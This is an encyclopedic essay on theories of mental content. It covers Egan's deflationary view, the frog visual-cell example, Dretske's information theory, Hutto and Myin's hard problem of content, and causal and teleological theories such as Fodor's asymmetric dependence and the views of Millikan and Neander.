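# Deflationary accounts of mental content and the question of genuine intentionality

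## Representation, content and aboutness

The content of a thought, a perception or a brain state is what that state represents. A belief can represent Paris as crowded, and neuroscientists describe cells in the brain as representing edges or places. A central problem in the philosophy of mind is how a physical state comes to have content. Most recent philosophers have tried to solve it by looking for a natural relation, such as a causal one, between the state and what it represents. On deflationary accounts, talk of representation does not depend on any such special relation. The chief deflationary account is Frances Egan's. She holds that the brain states are real and have causal effects, but that theorists assign contents to them for explanatory purposes.

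In a much-discussed example, a cell in a frog's visual system fires when a small dark object moves across the frog's field of view. The frog's tongue then shoots out and may catch a fly. Scientists and philosophers often say that the cell "represents a fly" when it fires. What makes that description true, if it is true?

The physiology behind the example comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). The experimenters recorded from single fibres running from the frog's eye to its brain while they used magnets to move objects in front of the eye. One group of fibres did not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark object, but fired strongly when something small and dark moved through the part of the scene they covered. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of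 flowers and grass in front of the eye. They responded when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together. The experimenters wrote that they had been tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

Without that nickname, the findings describe only what does and does not make a fibre fire. The nickname adds the claim that the firing is about a bug. The same paper compares the eye to a man who watches the clouds and sends coded reports to a weather station. But the man knows what clouds are and means something by his code, and it is far from obvious what in a frog's retina could correspond to that knowledge or meaning.

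### Aboutness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality, or "aboutness", as the power of minds and mental states to be about, or stand for, things, properties and states of affairs. Intentions to act are only one example, since a belief that a train is late and a fear of missing it also have intentionality. The term comes from a Latin root that suggests aiming. Its modern use goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, are directed at an object.

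Ordinary relations, including causal ones, require both of the things they relate to exist, but aboutness apparently does not. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. This led Brentano to suggest in 1911 that aboutness is only "quasi-relational". Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007) makes a similar point about the name "Zeus", which counts as a case of intentionality because it purports to stand for something, even though it fails to. Anyone who hopes to explain aboutness by a causal link between a brain state and an object therefore has to explain how a brain state can be about something that doesn't exist.

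### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

The vehicle of a representation is the physical state or structure that carries a content, and the content is what the vehicle represents. The two are easy to confuse. The vehicle is a pattern of neural firing in the frog and a pattern of ink on a page. Egan stresses in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that whatever a representation causes, it causes through its vehicle. The firing triggers the frog's tongue strike through its electrical and chemical effects on other cells, and it would have those effects whatever anyone took it to represent.

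On Egan's definition, a state has content if and only if it represents things as being a certain way. Such a state has a satisfaction condition, the condition under which it represents accurately, and it misrepresents when that condition does not hold. For example, the satisfaction condition of the belief that the kettle is on is that the kettle is on, so the belief misrepresents when the kettle is off.

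Many philosophers use the possibility of misrepresentation to distinguish real representation from mere signs. Smoke is a sign of fire, and spots on the face are a sign of measles. Feser (2010), summarising an article by Fred Dretske, explains such "natural signs" as more or less reliable indicators of the things that typically cause them in a law-like way. But natural signs do not misrepresent. If a stage machine fills a theatre with smoke, a person who runs for the exit is wrong to think there is a fire, but the smoke itself does not misrepresent anything.

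Dretske concluded in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that the notion worth explaining depends on "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong" (quoted in Egan, *How to Think about Mental Content*). He thought that a system's getting things right amounts to something like meaning only if the system could also have got them wrong. A thermometer does not hold a correct opinion about the temperature just by being at that temperature.

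The test is harder to apply than it looks, because whether a state misrepresents anything depends on its satisfaction condition. Suppose an experimenter drags a pellet past the frog, the cell fires and the frog strikes. Lettvin and colleagues say that any small moving object can easily fool a frog, but that does not settle whether the firing misrepresented the pellet. If the firing represents a fly, it was in error. If it represents a small dark moving thing, it was accurate, and the frog was merely unlucky in what it swallowed. The physical events are the same on both descriptions. Egan therefore holds that determinate content and the possibility of error are linked, because a theory that cannot settle a state's satisfaction condition cannot support the claim that the state sometimes occurs when that condition is not met.

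### Original and derived intentionality

Something can misrepresent without having the kind of aboutness that minds seem to have. Speaks lists the needle of a car's fuel gauge among the things that exhibit intentionality, since its position is about the amount of petrol in the tank. A needle stuck at "full" when the tank is empty is wrong, but only because people built the gauge to show the fuel level and drivers read it that way. In a world with no drivers or engineers, a needle stuck at the same angle would not be wrong about anything.

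Philosophers mark this difference by distinguishing derived from original intentionality. Derived intentionality depends on interpreters or conventions, as with words, maps and road signs. A state has original intentionality if it is about something independently of anyone's interpretation. John Searle drew this contrast between thoughts and marks on paper, and Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* adopts it. The marks "there is a fly in the soup" mean what they do because of conventions among English speakers. A diner's thought that there is a fly in the soup is about the fly without the help of any convention or reader.

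The distinction also lets Brentano's defenders keep half of his thesis. Gauges and signposts are about things without being minds, so intentionality alone cannot be what makes something mental. Defenders can reply that only mental states have *original* intentionality, but they must then show how everything else gets its aboutness from minds. Speaks describes the best-developed attempt, which has two steps. What a speaker means by an utterance on an occasion depends on the beliefs the speaker intends to produce in the audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. What an expression means in a community then depends on what its speakers mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics object that people use language in private thought and sometimes communicate without such elaborate intentions. Most philosophers nevertheless agree, according to Speaks, that language somehow gets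 its intentionality from mental states.

If language gets its aboutness from thought, we still have to explain how mental states are about anything, since it would be circular to say that thought gets its aboutness from language. Frogs have no conventions for reading their own optic nerves, so either the firing is about a fly in its own right, or it is about a fly only because physiologists interpret it that way, as drivers interpret a fuel gauge as showing how much petrol is left.

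Philosophers often call original intentionality "intrinsic". The word can mislead, because it suggests that a state's content depends on nothing outside the head. Many who believe in original intentionality think that content depends heavily on outside factors, such as what has caused states of that kind in the past. They deny only that it depends on someone interpreting the state.

### What genuine intentionality is supposed to require

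Philosophers usually expect genuine intentionality to have three features. Its content is determinate, meaning that there is a fact about which satisfaction condition a state has. It allows for error. It is also independent of interpreters, so the state would have the same content if nobody ever described it. Something can have one of these features without another. Tree rings, for example, have the third feature but not the second, because they cannot be wrong. A fuel gauge can be wrong, but its content depends on interpreters.

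Some philosophers add that a state with genuine intentionality has its content essentially. Discussing Jerry Fodor, who defended the idea that the mind works on inner symbols, Egan explains that a state is essentially intentional if it has a content and would have been a different type of state had its content been different or absent. Beliefs seem to meet this condition, since a belief that was not about rain would not be the belief that it is raining. Inscriptions do not, since the same four letters, "gift", mean a present in English and poison in German.

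This fourth requirement is more disputable than the others because, as Egan observes, what is essential to a state depends on how one sorts states into types. A physiologist who classifies neurons by their connections and firing patterns could count two cells as the same type even if their contents differ, whereas a psychologist who classifies states by what they represent could not. So the claim that content is essential is a claim about which classification the science of the mind uses. It could be false even if mental states have determinate contents that do not depend on interpreters.

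### The naturalistic constraint

Original intentionality is underived, but that does not mean it cannot be explained. On the usual reading, Brentano thought it could not be explained, at least in terms that do not already involve intentionality. Most recent philosophers disagree. Fodor expected that physicists' completed list of the basic properties of things might include spin and charge but would not include aboutness. "If aboutness is real, it must be something else," he wrote in 1987. He thought semantic properties must be identical with properties that are neither semantic nor intentional, or must at least supervene on them, which means that two things could not differ in their semantic properties without also differing in these other properties. Hartry Field had made a parallel claim in 1975, that there are no "ultimately semantic" facts beyond those of physics, biology and the other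 sciences, so far as one can state those sciences without semantic concepts.

This conviction leads to the naturalistic constraint on theories of content. In Egan's formulation, a theory should specify, in non-semantic and non-intentional terms, at least a sufficient condition for a state to have a particular content. For the frog, this means completing the sentence "this firing represents a fly if …" without using "means", "refers to", "is interpreted as" or any related term after the "if". The restriction is meant to keep a theory of meaning from presupposing meaning. "If physiologists take it to represent a fly" fails because taking something to represent a fly is itself an intentional state.

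The constraint and the marks of genuine intentionality together require whatever fills the blank to be natural, to select one content out of many that fit the frog's behaviour about equally well, and to leave room for the frog's cell to be wrong. Tracking theories are meant to meet all these requirements at once by appealing to causes, biological functions or resemblance, but Egan argues that none has yet succeeded.

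### What "deflationary" means

Deflationists question whether a theory of representation needs to identify a relation that makes a brain state represent something. A deflationist about truth holds that calling the sentence "snow is white" true does little more than assert that snow is white, so the word "true" is useful without naming some deep relation between sentences and the world. Similarly, a deflationist about representation keeps using the word "representation", and may think science would lose a great deal without it, but does not think it names a substantive relation between brain states and things. This position differs from the view that there are no representations, and from fictionalism, which holds that representations are useful fictions. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026) presents Egan's position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism.

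Egan summarizes her deflationary account in three claims in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which introduces her 2025 book. First, treating a mental or neural state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, content is not essential to the state, which might have had a different content or none. Third, people always have pragmatic reasons for attributing content, which depend on their purposes in describing the state. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies describe the result as realism about vehicles combined with pragmatism about content. Their subtitle, "Uneasy bedfellows", suggests they doubt that the two are easily combined.

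These claims seem to reject the usual requirements. The second rejects essential content, and the third makes content depend on the purposes of whoever attributes it. Egan accepts much of this. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she argues that the states described by computational theories of the mind lack the marks of intrinsic intentionality, and should lack them, because a theory meant to explain how meaning fits into the natural world makes no progress if it puts more unexplained meaning into the brain. But people do seem to have thoughts that are about things, whether or not anyone is explaining them. This raises the questions of whether an account on which content comes from the explainer can provide that kind of aboutness, and whether it needs to.

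## Why covariation alone does not make a state mean something

The simplest natural relation between the frog's cell and a fly is that the cell tends to fire when a fly is in view. Philosophers call such a lawful or reliable correlation covariation. It looks like a promising basis for content because scientists can measure it and it holds whether or not anyone notices. People also treat it as a kind of meaning when they say that smoke means fire, or that the rings in a trunk mean the tree is eighty years old.

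In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice used the term natural meaning for the kind of covariation that links smoke to fire, and contrasted it with the kind of meaning that words and signals have. Natural signs such as smoke and measles spots cannot misrepresent. Three rings on a bus's bell, however, mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has miscounted and there are empty seats. A belief likewise keeps its content when it is false. Anyone who wants to build content out of natural meaning therefore has to explain how that content can be false.

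### Information as covariation

Fred Dretske developed the most influential account of natural meaning, under the name of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, states that a signal r carries the information that s is F when two conditions hold:

P(s is F | r and k) = 1

P(s is F | k) < 1

A signal carries the information that something is the case if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows about the possibilities (k), makes certain what was not certain given k alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of this, given the reading, is exactly 1.

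Defining information in terms of what the receiver already knows may seem to break the naturalistic constraint. Dretske answered that we can apply the definition again to that knowledge, and repeat this until we reach information that depends on no earlier knowledge. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, knows of no detailed version of this solution. Either way, the problem of error arises even when k, the receiver's prior knowledge, is empty.

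Two things can match by coincidence without either carrying information about the other. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its room because it would have shown a different reading if the room had been warmer or colder, but it carries no information about a room across town that happens to be at the same temperature.

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A signal could then make it 0.91 probable that an object is small and 0.91 probable that it is dark, and so carry both pieces of information, without carrying the information that the object is small and dark, since the probability of both might be only about 0.83. Information could also be lost along a chain, even if every link met the threshold. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable. Finally, Dretske thought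 any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that the ball is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that such a person has the information that it is red.

On this definition there is no false information. Dretske welcomed that result, saying that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. He also thought that information already has a trace of intentionality. If all the spheres in a room happen to be plastic, a neural state might depend on an object's being a sphere without depending in the same way on its being plastic, and it would then carry the first piece of information without the second. But a signal usually carries many pieces of information at once. For example, a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information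 that it is a rectangle.

Many critics find the requirement too strict. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, calls it a mistake, and Scarantino points out that real signals rarely make anything certain. Dretske defended it by arguing that people always hold some background conditions fixed when they talk about information. The spring in a voltmeter could break, but engineers ignore that possibility when they say that the needle carries information about the voltage. Scarantino replies that some failures are too ordinary to ignore, such as children ringing a doorbell and running away. Dretske also conceded that deciding what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic, although he thought the same was true of everyday talk of knowledge. This concession makes the strict definition less independent of people's purposes than it first appears.

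The looser definition of information does not require certainty. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who deny that all cognition involves content, hold that one state of affairs carries information about another if and only if the two "covary lawfully, or reliably enough" (quoted in Miłkowski, *The Hard Problem of Content*, 2015).

### One cell and a hundred firings

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem with both definitions. Suppose a frog's cell fires 100 times, 90 times when a fly is in front of the frog and 10 times when an experimenter drags a pellet past. Every time, the object casts a small dark patch on the retina. Suppose also that these proportions reflect stable regularities and not luck, so we can treat them as probabilities.

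| Condition | Holds in how many of 100 firings | Strict definition | Threshold of 0.85 | Threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly | 90 | No | Yes | No |
| There is a pellet | 10 | No | No | No |
| There is a fly or a pellet | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is a small dark patch on the retina | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the strict definition, the firing carries the information that there is a fly or a pellet, and that there is a small dark patch on the retina, but not that there is a fly. If either of the first two is the content of the firing, all ten firings at pellets were accurate.

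No other stimulus could produce a mistake either. Suppose the cell fires for the 101st time at a passing shadow. Then "there is a fly or a pellet" no longer has a probability of 1, and the firing carries only the information that there is a fly, a pellet or a shadow. Each apparent error adds another item to the list. In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert describes the same result for a person who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. That person's "cow" state carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse. By definition, a signal carries the information that a condition holds only if the condition holds whenever the signal occurs, so that information is never false.

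The looser definition seems to do better because it allows for error, but its result depends on the threshold we choose. With a threshold of 0.85, the firing carries the information that there is a fly, and we can call the ten firings at pellets errors, but with a threshold of 0.95 it does not carry that information. Nothing in the frog or its pond favours one threshold over the other. The result also depends on where the frog lives. In a laboratory where half the firings were at pellets, the firing would not carry the information at either threshold, although the cell would be the same.

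Even a well-motivated threshold would not solve the problem. The patch on the retina passes every threshold that the fly passes, and it has a higher probability. If we choose the condition that correlates best with the firing, we get the patch, or "fly or pellet", and firing at a pellet again doesn't count as an error. The looser definition therefore allows for error only if something other than the strength of the correlation has already singled out the fly.

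Scarantino sets no threshold. On his theory, a signal carries information about any state of affairs whose probability it changes. Suppose that before the cell fires there is a 2% chance that a fly is in view and a 0.1% chance that a pellet is. The firing raises these chances to 90% and 10%, so it carries information about both. This works well for alarm calls, which can inform an animal about eagles without guaranteeing that one is there. But Scarantino identifies a signal's informational content with the support it gives to all the possible states of affairs taken together, and this does not pick out one condition that must hold for the firing to be accurate.

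### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin turned the gap between covariation and content into a general challenge in their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*. Enactivists explain cognition through an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, and Hutto and Myin defend a radical version on which the basic forms of cognition have no content at all. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, reconstructs their argument in detail. Its main steps are these:

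1. A state with content represents things as being a certain way, so there are conditions under which it is true or accurate.
2. Covariation between two states of affairs merely holds or fails to hold. Neither state of affairs is thereby true or false of the other.
3. The ordinary scientific notion of information, on which a fingerprint carries information about the person who left it, is a notion of covariation.
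4. So the ordinary scientific notion of information does not supply content.

Hutto and Myin's slogan is that covariance doesn't constitute content. The number of a tree's rings covaries with its age, but neither asserts anything about the other. They think the same is true of brain states that reliably correspond to things outside the head. The "hard problem of content" is to explain, in terms a naturalist can accept, how content arises. They test explanations with the philosopher Michael Wheeler's Muggle constraint, named after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. An explanation passes if it appeals to nothing magical.

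Hutto and Myin choose to keep naturalism and stop using informational content to explain basic cognition, but they leave other options open. A naturalist could hold that content exists without reducing to covariation, and hope that future physics or metaphysics will reveal a systematic link between them. Hutto and Myin see no good grounds for that hope. Hutto mentions two more options in the comments under Piccinini's *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a critical blog post about the book. Theorists could treat representation as a basic posit justified by the successes of cognitive science, or treat talk of content as a useful fiction, though Hutto doubts that fictionalism will ultimately work. He also says the argument was meant to show that, without a developed theory of content, representationalists cannot claim to have ruled out accounts of cognition that do without content. It was never meant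 to refute representationalism outright.

### Testing the premises

Piccinini objects to the requirement that content have the features of linguistic meaning, such as reference and truth. He asks whether, if Hutto and Myin reserve the word "representation" for states with those features, cognitive scientists may call theirs "schmepresentations" and carry on. Coelho Mollo (2015) similarly argues in *Being Clear on Content* that cognitive science needs a kind of content that does not have to be involved in beliefs and desires. But Hutto replies that he and Myin recognise content wherever there are satisfaction conditions, which need not be truth conditions or belong to anything like a sentence. On that reading, the premise requires only that a state can be correct or incorrect, which Dretske also required. Rupert thinks scientists may define their technical terms without matching everyday usage,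 but he still includes the capacity to misrepresent among the properties that make the word "representation" appropriate.

Miłkowski, who otherwise defends representations against Hutto and Myin, supports the premise that covariation merely holds or fails to hold. He argues that if a relation between a state and its target constituted content, false content would be impossible, because a relation holds only when both of the things it relates exist. He adds that covariation is symmetrical and representation need not be. If a tree's rings covary with its age, its age covaries with its rings, but the age does not represent the rings. The argument from error works against both definitions of covariation, but the argument from symmetry works only against the looser one. Dretske's conditional probability has a direction, since a cell might fire only when there is a dark patch on the retina, although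 many dark patches do not make it fire.

Rupert reports that, for Dretske, a state that merely indicates something cannot misrepresent it and so is not yet a representation. Hutto and Myin sometimes make their case against indication in ways that are easier to answer. Rupert quotes their statement that "Bits of the world do not indicate other bits of the world", and replies that Dretske gave "indicate" a precise mathematical definition and put words such as "say" and "tell" in scare quotes. This defends the definition well but does not explain how a state could be in error. Hutto and Myin also objected that smoke indicates fire only to someone who uses it as a sign. Cameron Buckner, defending Dretske in the comments on Piccinini's post, replied that Dretske had explained in 1986 why indication needs no interpreter. Even if Buckner is right, natural meaning guarantees truth and so leaves no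 room for error.

The premise about the scientific notion of information is the weakest of the three. Miłkowski points to two other notions. One is structural similarity, the relation between a good model and what it models. The other is control information, which comes from the cybernetics pioneer Donald MacKay, who analysed the meaning of a message by how it changes the receiver's readiness to act. The power lamp on a stereo has only two states, but it can affect many of its owner's choices, whereas a screen full of text makes little difference to someone who cannot read. So there is more to information than covariation. But Miłkowski grants that neither notion constitutes content by itself, so they do not show that a state has content just because it carries information.

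### Who relied on covariation alone?

Miłkowski's main objection is that the argument applies to almost no actual theory. The only theory he mentions that rests content on covariation or causation alone is a crude one that Fodor half-jokingly attributed to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Dretske's own summary of his theory supports Miłkowski. Dretske describes a belief as an internal structure that has acquired, through learning, the role of carrying certain information, and a false belief as one that fails to perform that role. Theories of this kind add further conditions, such as a biological function, to covariation. When Buckner made the same point about Dretske, Hutto answered that everybody should then accept the argument's first step, and that covariation plus selection does not produce content either.

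Hutto's answer contains two claims. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the first, that covariation is not enough for content. The second, that covariation plus a function is not enough either, is controversial. The four-step argument cannot settle it because its premises are only about covariation. Hutto and Myin therefore need a separate argument about functions, and Salis notes that their later reply to Miłkowski is mostly such an argument.

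Miłkowski also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. They accept that language users have thoughts that can be true or false, but deny that basic minds do. Yet nobody has a complete account of truth conditions for natural languages either. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formalised languages and repeatedly stressed that his definition did not work for natural ones. Philosophers can state the truth conditions of simple English sentences, but vision scientists can also give partial accounts of when certain perceptual states are accurate. Miłkowski argues that if the lack of a full theory counts against content in a frog, it should also count against content in English. And anyone who denies content everywhere has to deny that anything is true, including their own denial.

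Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, reply that the problem is impossibly hard only for naturalists who limit themselves to too narrow a set of resources. They draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences to explain how content arises with shared practices such as language. This reply is consistent, since one set of resources can fail without every set failing. But other naturalists can make the same reply, because they too have more than covariation to work with. Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, adds that Hutto and Myin's own account of basic minds faces a familiar problem. They hold that a frog's tongue-snapping is directed at flies because of its biological function, even though it doesn't represent them. Raleigh argues that the function does not determine whether the target is flies, flying food or anything else that would nourish a frog.

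### An older version of the point

Salis traces the agreed point back to Wilfrid Sellars, who in 1956 attacked what he called the myth of the given, the idea that sensory episodes alone can supply knowledge. Salis illustrates the objection with examples of reliable response. Iron reliably rusts in some environments and not in others. A parrot may squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red, but it does not know what follows from something being red and cannot give reasons for what it utters. On Sellars's view, such a response is not yet a judgment.

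The comparison needs some care, because a false belief has content but is not knowledge. Reliable responses could likewise fall short of knowledge and still have content. Salis anticipates a similar objection and answers it with a later idea of Sellars's, that a person can be aware of something that belongs to a category without being aware of it *as* belonging to that category. The invented cell illustrates this. Its hundred firings are not already sorted into responses to flies, to small moving things and to retinal patches, so anyone who infers one of these contents from the correlation has assumed the sorting.

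Hutto and Myin conclude that accounts of basic cognition should do without representations, but Salis instead suggests a broader naturalism that includes the norms of social practices, which are not mysterious even if nobody can reduce them to causes. On this view, content in the full sense belongs to language users, and animals have representations only in the weaker sense that their internal states track their surroundings. This would not satisfy anyone who thinks the frog's cell can be wrong about a pellet in the way a person can.

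### What covariation can still contribute

Neuroscientists might reasonably ask why they should wait for this dispute to end before talking about representations. The philosopher Matteo Colombo argued that neural representations help to explain how people comply with social norms. Hutto and Myin (2014), in *Neural representations not needed*, criticised the failure to recognise the hard problem and the confusion of claims about what makes something a representation with claims about what representations explain. Colombo responded by clarifying which kind of neural representationalism he meant and commenting on the hard problem. Miłkowski defends scientific practice more generally, arguing that scientists may use a notion to explain other things before anyone has explained the notion itself, as experimenters rely on measurement without first giving a theory of it. That seems right about science,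 but it does not answer the philosophical question of what makes the firing represent a fly.

Covariation could still be part of what makes a state mean something. William Ramsey, a critic of representational theories, argues that relations such as covariation occur throughout nature, including in thermostats and immune systems, and so cannot give a state a distinctively representational role. Rupert replies that the same reasoning would discredit nearly every science except fundamental physics. Electrostatic forces act everywhere and help to explain DNA transcription, but nobody concludes that DNA transcription is a bogus concept. Rupert proposes that a unit that tracks something becomes a mental representation when its tracking helps to guide intelligent behaviour within a cognitive system with distinctive ways of processing, such as learning from error.

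The hard problem shows that covariation is not enough by itself, but it leaves open whether covariation combined with something else in nature is enough. For the frog, the additional factor would have to make the cell's firing mean the fly, rather than "fly or pellet" or the patch on the retina, even when the cell fires at a pellet. It would also have to do this without relying on anyone's interpretation.

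## Attempts to fix content by adding causes, functions or resemblance

Tracking theories hold that a state represents something by keeping track of it in some natural way. They supplement covariation with biological functions, resemblance or causes of a special kind. The standard test case is still the frog, along with the toad, which catches prey in a similar way. Most parties agree about what makes the animal's cells fire and what it does next, but they disagree about which of these facts fix the content.

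### Three kinds of indeterminacy

The content of the frog's firing is open in three respects, and a theory can settle one of them without settling the others.

The near-or-far problem arises because a perceptual state has a chain of causes. A fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern makes the cell fire. The firing correlates with both the fly and the retinal pattern, so correlation alone doesn't determine which of them it represents. When people see a chair across a room, they represent a solid object, not a pattern on their retinas. Otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022), they would not try to walk over and sit on it. A theory of perception therefore needs to explain how a perceptual state can represent the distant object rather than the nearer causes.

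The description problem remains even if the content is something out in the pond, because the same object is a fly, a piece of frog food and a small dark moving thing. Philosophers have defended each of these as the content, and the choice affects which firings count as errors. If the frog snaps at a beetle, the firing was an error only if it meant "fly". Even "small dark moving thing" is shorthand, since according to the University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition*, the cells that Lettvin and colleagues studied fire only if the object has a convex outline and enters the cell's part of the visual field from outside.

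The last problem comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because all three are present whenever a rabbit is. Likewise, wherever there is a fly there is also an undetached part of a fly.

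### Adding the right kind of cause

On the crude causal theory, a state represents flies if and only if it is always caused by flies. If a pellet causes the state even once, its content becomes "fly or pellet", as it did on Dretske's strict definition of information. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. To solve it, a causal theorist has to separate the causes that fix the content from those that produce mistakes.

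Dretske's solution in 1981 was a learning period, in which a teacher makes sure that the learner's state occurs only in response to the right things, in good light and without distractions. Once the state has acquired the function of responding to those things, the learning period ends, and anything else that sets the state off produces an error. For the frog, this would mean that only flies made the cell fire early on, and that a later firing at a pellet was a mistake.

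The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out two objections from Fodor to fixing content by a learning period. First, learning has no principled stopping point, since people go on correcting themselves throughout their lives. Second, the cell would have fired at a pellet if one had passed during the learning period, so it seems just as true that the frog learned to respond to flies or pellets and happened not to meet a pellet. Appealing to a teacher who meant the learner to pick out flies would break the naturalistic constraint. A learning period also fits these animals poorly. *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* traces the toad's prey-catching to innate mechanisms that experience can only partly modify, so the response does not begin with training.

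Fodor's alternative, asymmetric dependence, concerns how causal laws depend on one another. On this theory, a state R represents flies if:

1. It is a law that flies cause R.
2. Anything else that causes R does so only because flies do, and flies do not cause R only because the other things do.
3. This dependence holds at a given time and is not just a matter of history.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because food made them salivate earlier, although salivation does not mean food. On this account, the frog's cell fires at pellets only because it fires at flies. If it stopped firing at flies, it would stop firing at pellets too, but it could stop firing at pellets and still fire at flies. The content would then be "fly", and firing at a pellet would be an error.

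But the frog does not seem to work this way. If flies became large and pale, they would no longer make the cell fire, but pellets still would, because they would still be small and dark. So the effect of pellets does not depend on the effect of flies. Both depend on the cell's response to small dark moving things, which in turn depends on its response to a retinal pattern. The encyclopedia describes a parallel difficulty about dogs. If a single visual pattern connected dogs to a person's "dog" state, the theory would imply that the state represents the pattern. People recognise dogs by many sights and sounds, so the assumption of a single pattern is unrealistic for them, but it is much more realistic for a single cell connected to a frog's eye. Having many routes does not solve the problem either, because there may then be no one law on which all the others depend.

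Critics also ask why the laws should depend on each other at all, since an electrode could make the cell fire whether or not flies did. In the human case, foxes might set off the "dog" state because people associate foxes with dogs and the state means "dog", but this explanation assumes the meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain.

Solving the disjunction problem and the near-or-far problem separately is not enough, because the two solutions have to work together. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this combined task "the hard problem" for theories that define content purely through causes and probabilities. (It is not the same as Hutto and Myin's hard problem of content.)

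### Adding biological function

Teleological theories, or teleosemantics, rely on the biological notion of function. On the most common account, an organ's function is what past organs of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it. This allows for error without appealing to anyone's intentions.

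Dretske turned to functions in 1986, suggesting that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He illustrated a difficulty for this view with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer the bacteria down into oxygen-free sediment, but an experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria have then misrepresented their surroundings if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske responded that determinate content requires the ability to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant feature, so that there is no fixed list of immediate causes for the state to represent. Critics dispute whether this works, and it gives no determinate content to inborn responses.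 Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

Ruth Millikan starts from how a representation is used and treats each one as a message from a producer to a consumer. When a beaver splashes its tail, the consumers are nearby beavers, which dive for cover. The splash means danger at that time and place because, in the past, diving helped beavers survive when splashes corresponded to danger. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the system that controls the tongue strike. The strike has helped frogs survive by feeding them when the firing corresponded to food, so Millikan holds that the firing means "frog food here now". This also solves the near-or-far problem, because the strike feeds the frog only if the firing corresponds to food and not just to a retinal image.

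One objection is that the content becomes far too specific. An infected fly or a nearby crow would also have prevented the strike from benefiting the frog, so the content might have to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system cannot have the function of producing such a specific message, because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries that information. Another objection comes from Paul Pietroski, who imagines creatures called kimu. A mutation lets them detect red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. Because this happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, natural selection spreads the mutation. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state means "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski thinks it means "red", since the kimu would happily join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan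 accepts the result and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

David Papineau also gives priority to use. In his original theory, the content of a desire is the effect that past selection favoured it for producing, and the content of a belief is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it acts with. He at first doubted that animals without beliefs and desires have determinate contents, but *Teleosemantics* (2016) offers a more general account that covers them. On this account, an alarm call gets its content from the behaviour of the monkeys that respond to it, not from the monkey that gives it. For the frog, the content would be whatever condition ensures that the strike does its job, which again suggests food.

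Karen Neander looked instead at what the sensory system responds to. On her definition, a sensory state R has the content C if:

1. Natural selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. Where natural selection also favoured producing R in response to a nearer cause, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second condition is Neander's answer to the near-or-far problem. The frog's visual system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to things in the pond, not the other way round. The first condition rules out "food", because a frog's eye cannot detect nutritional value, and natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. She therefore holds that the content is roughly "small dark moving thing". For the toad, she proposed "moving wormlike stimulus at location x", based on research on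 T5-2 cells in the optic tectum, a part of the toad's brain. These cells respond to wormlike movement whether or not the object is edible.

On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented anything. But a frog with damage to its thalamus can make errors. It will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its cells are then firing at things they do not have the function of responding to. Some critics doubt that Neander's second condition is consistent with her basic idea. Peter Schulte thinks it is consistent but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell, and he has developed a modified version.

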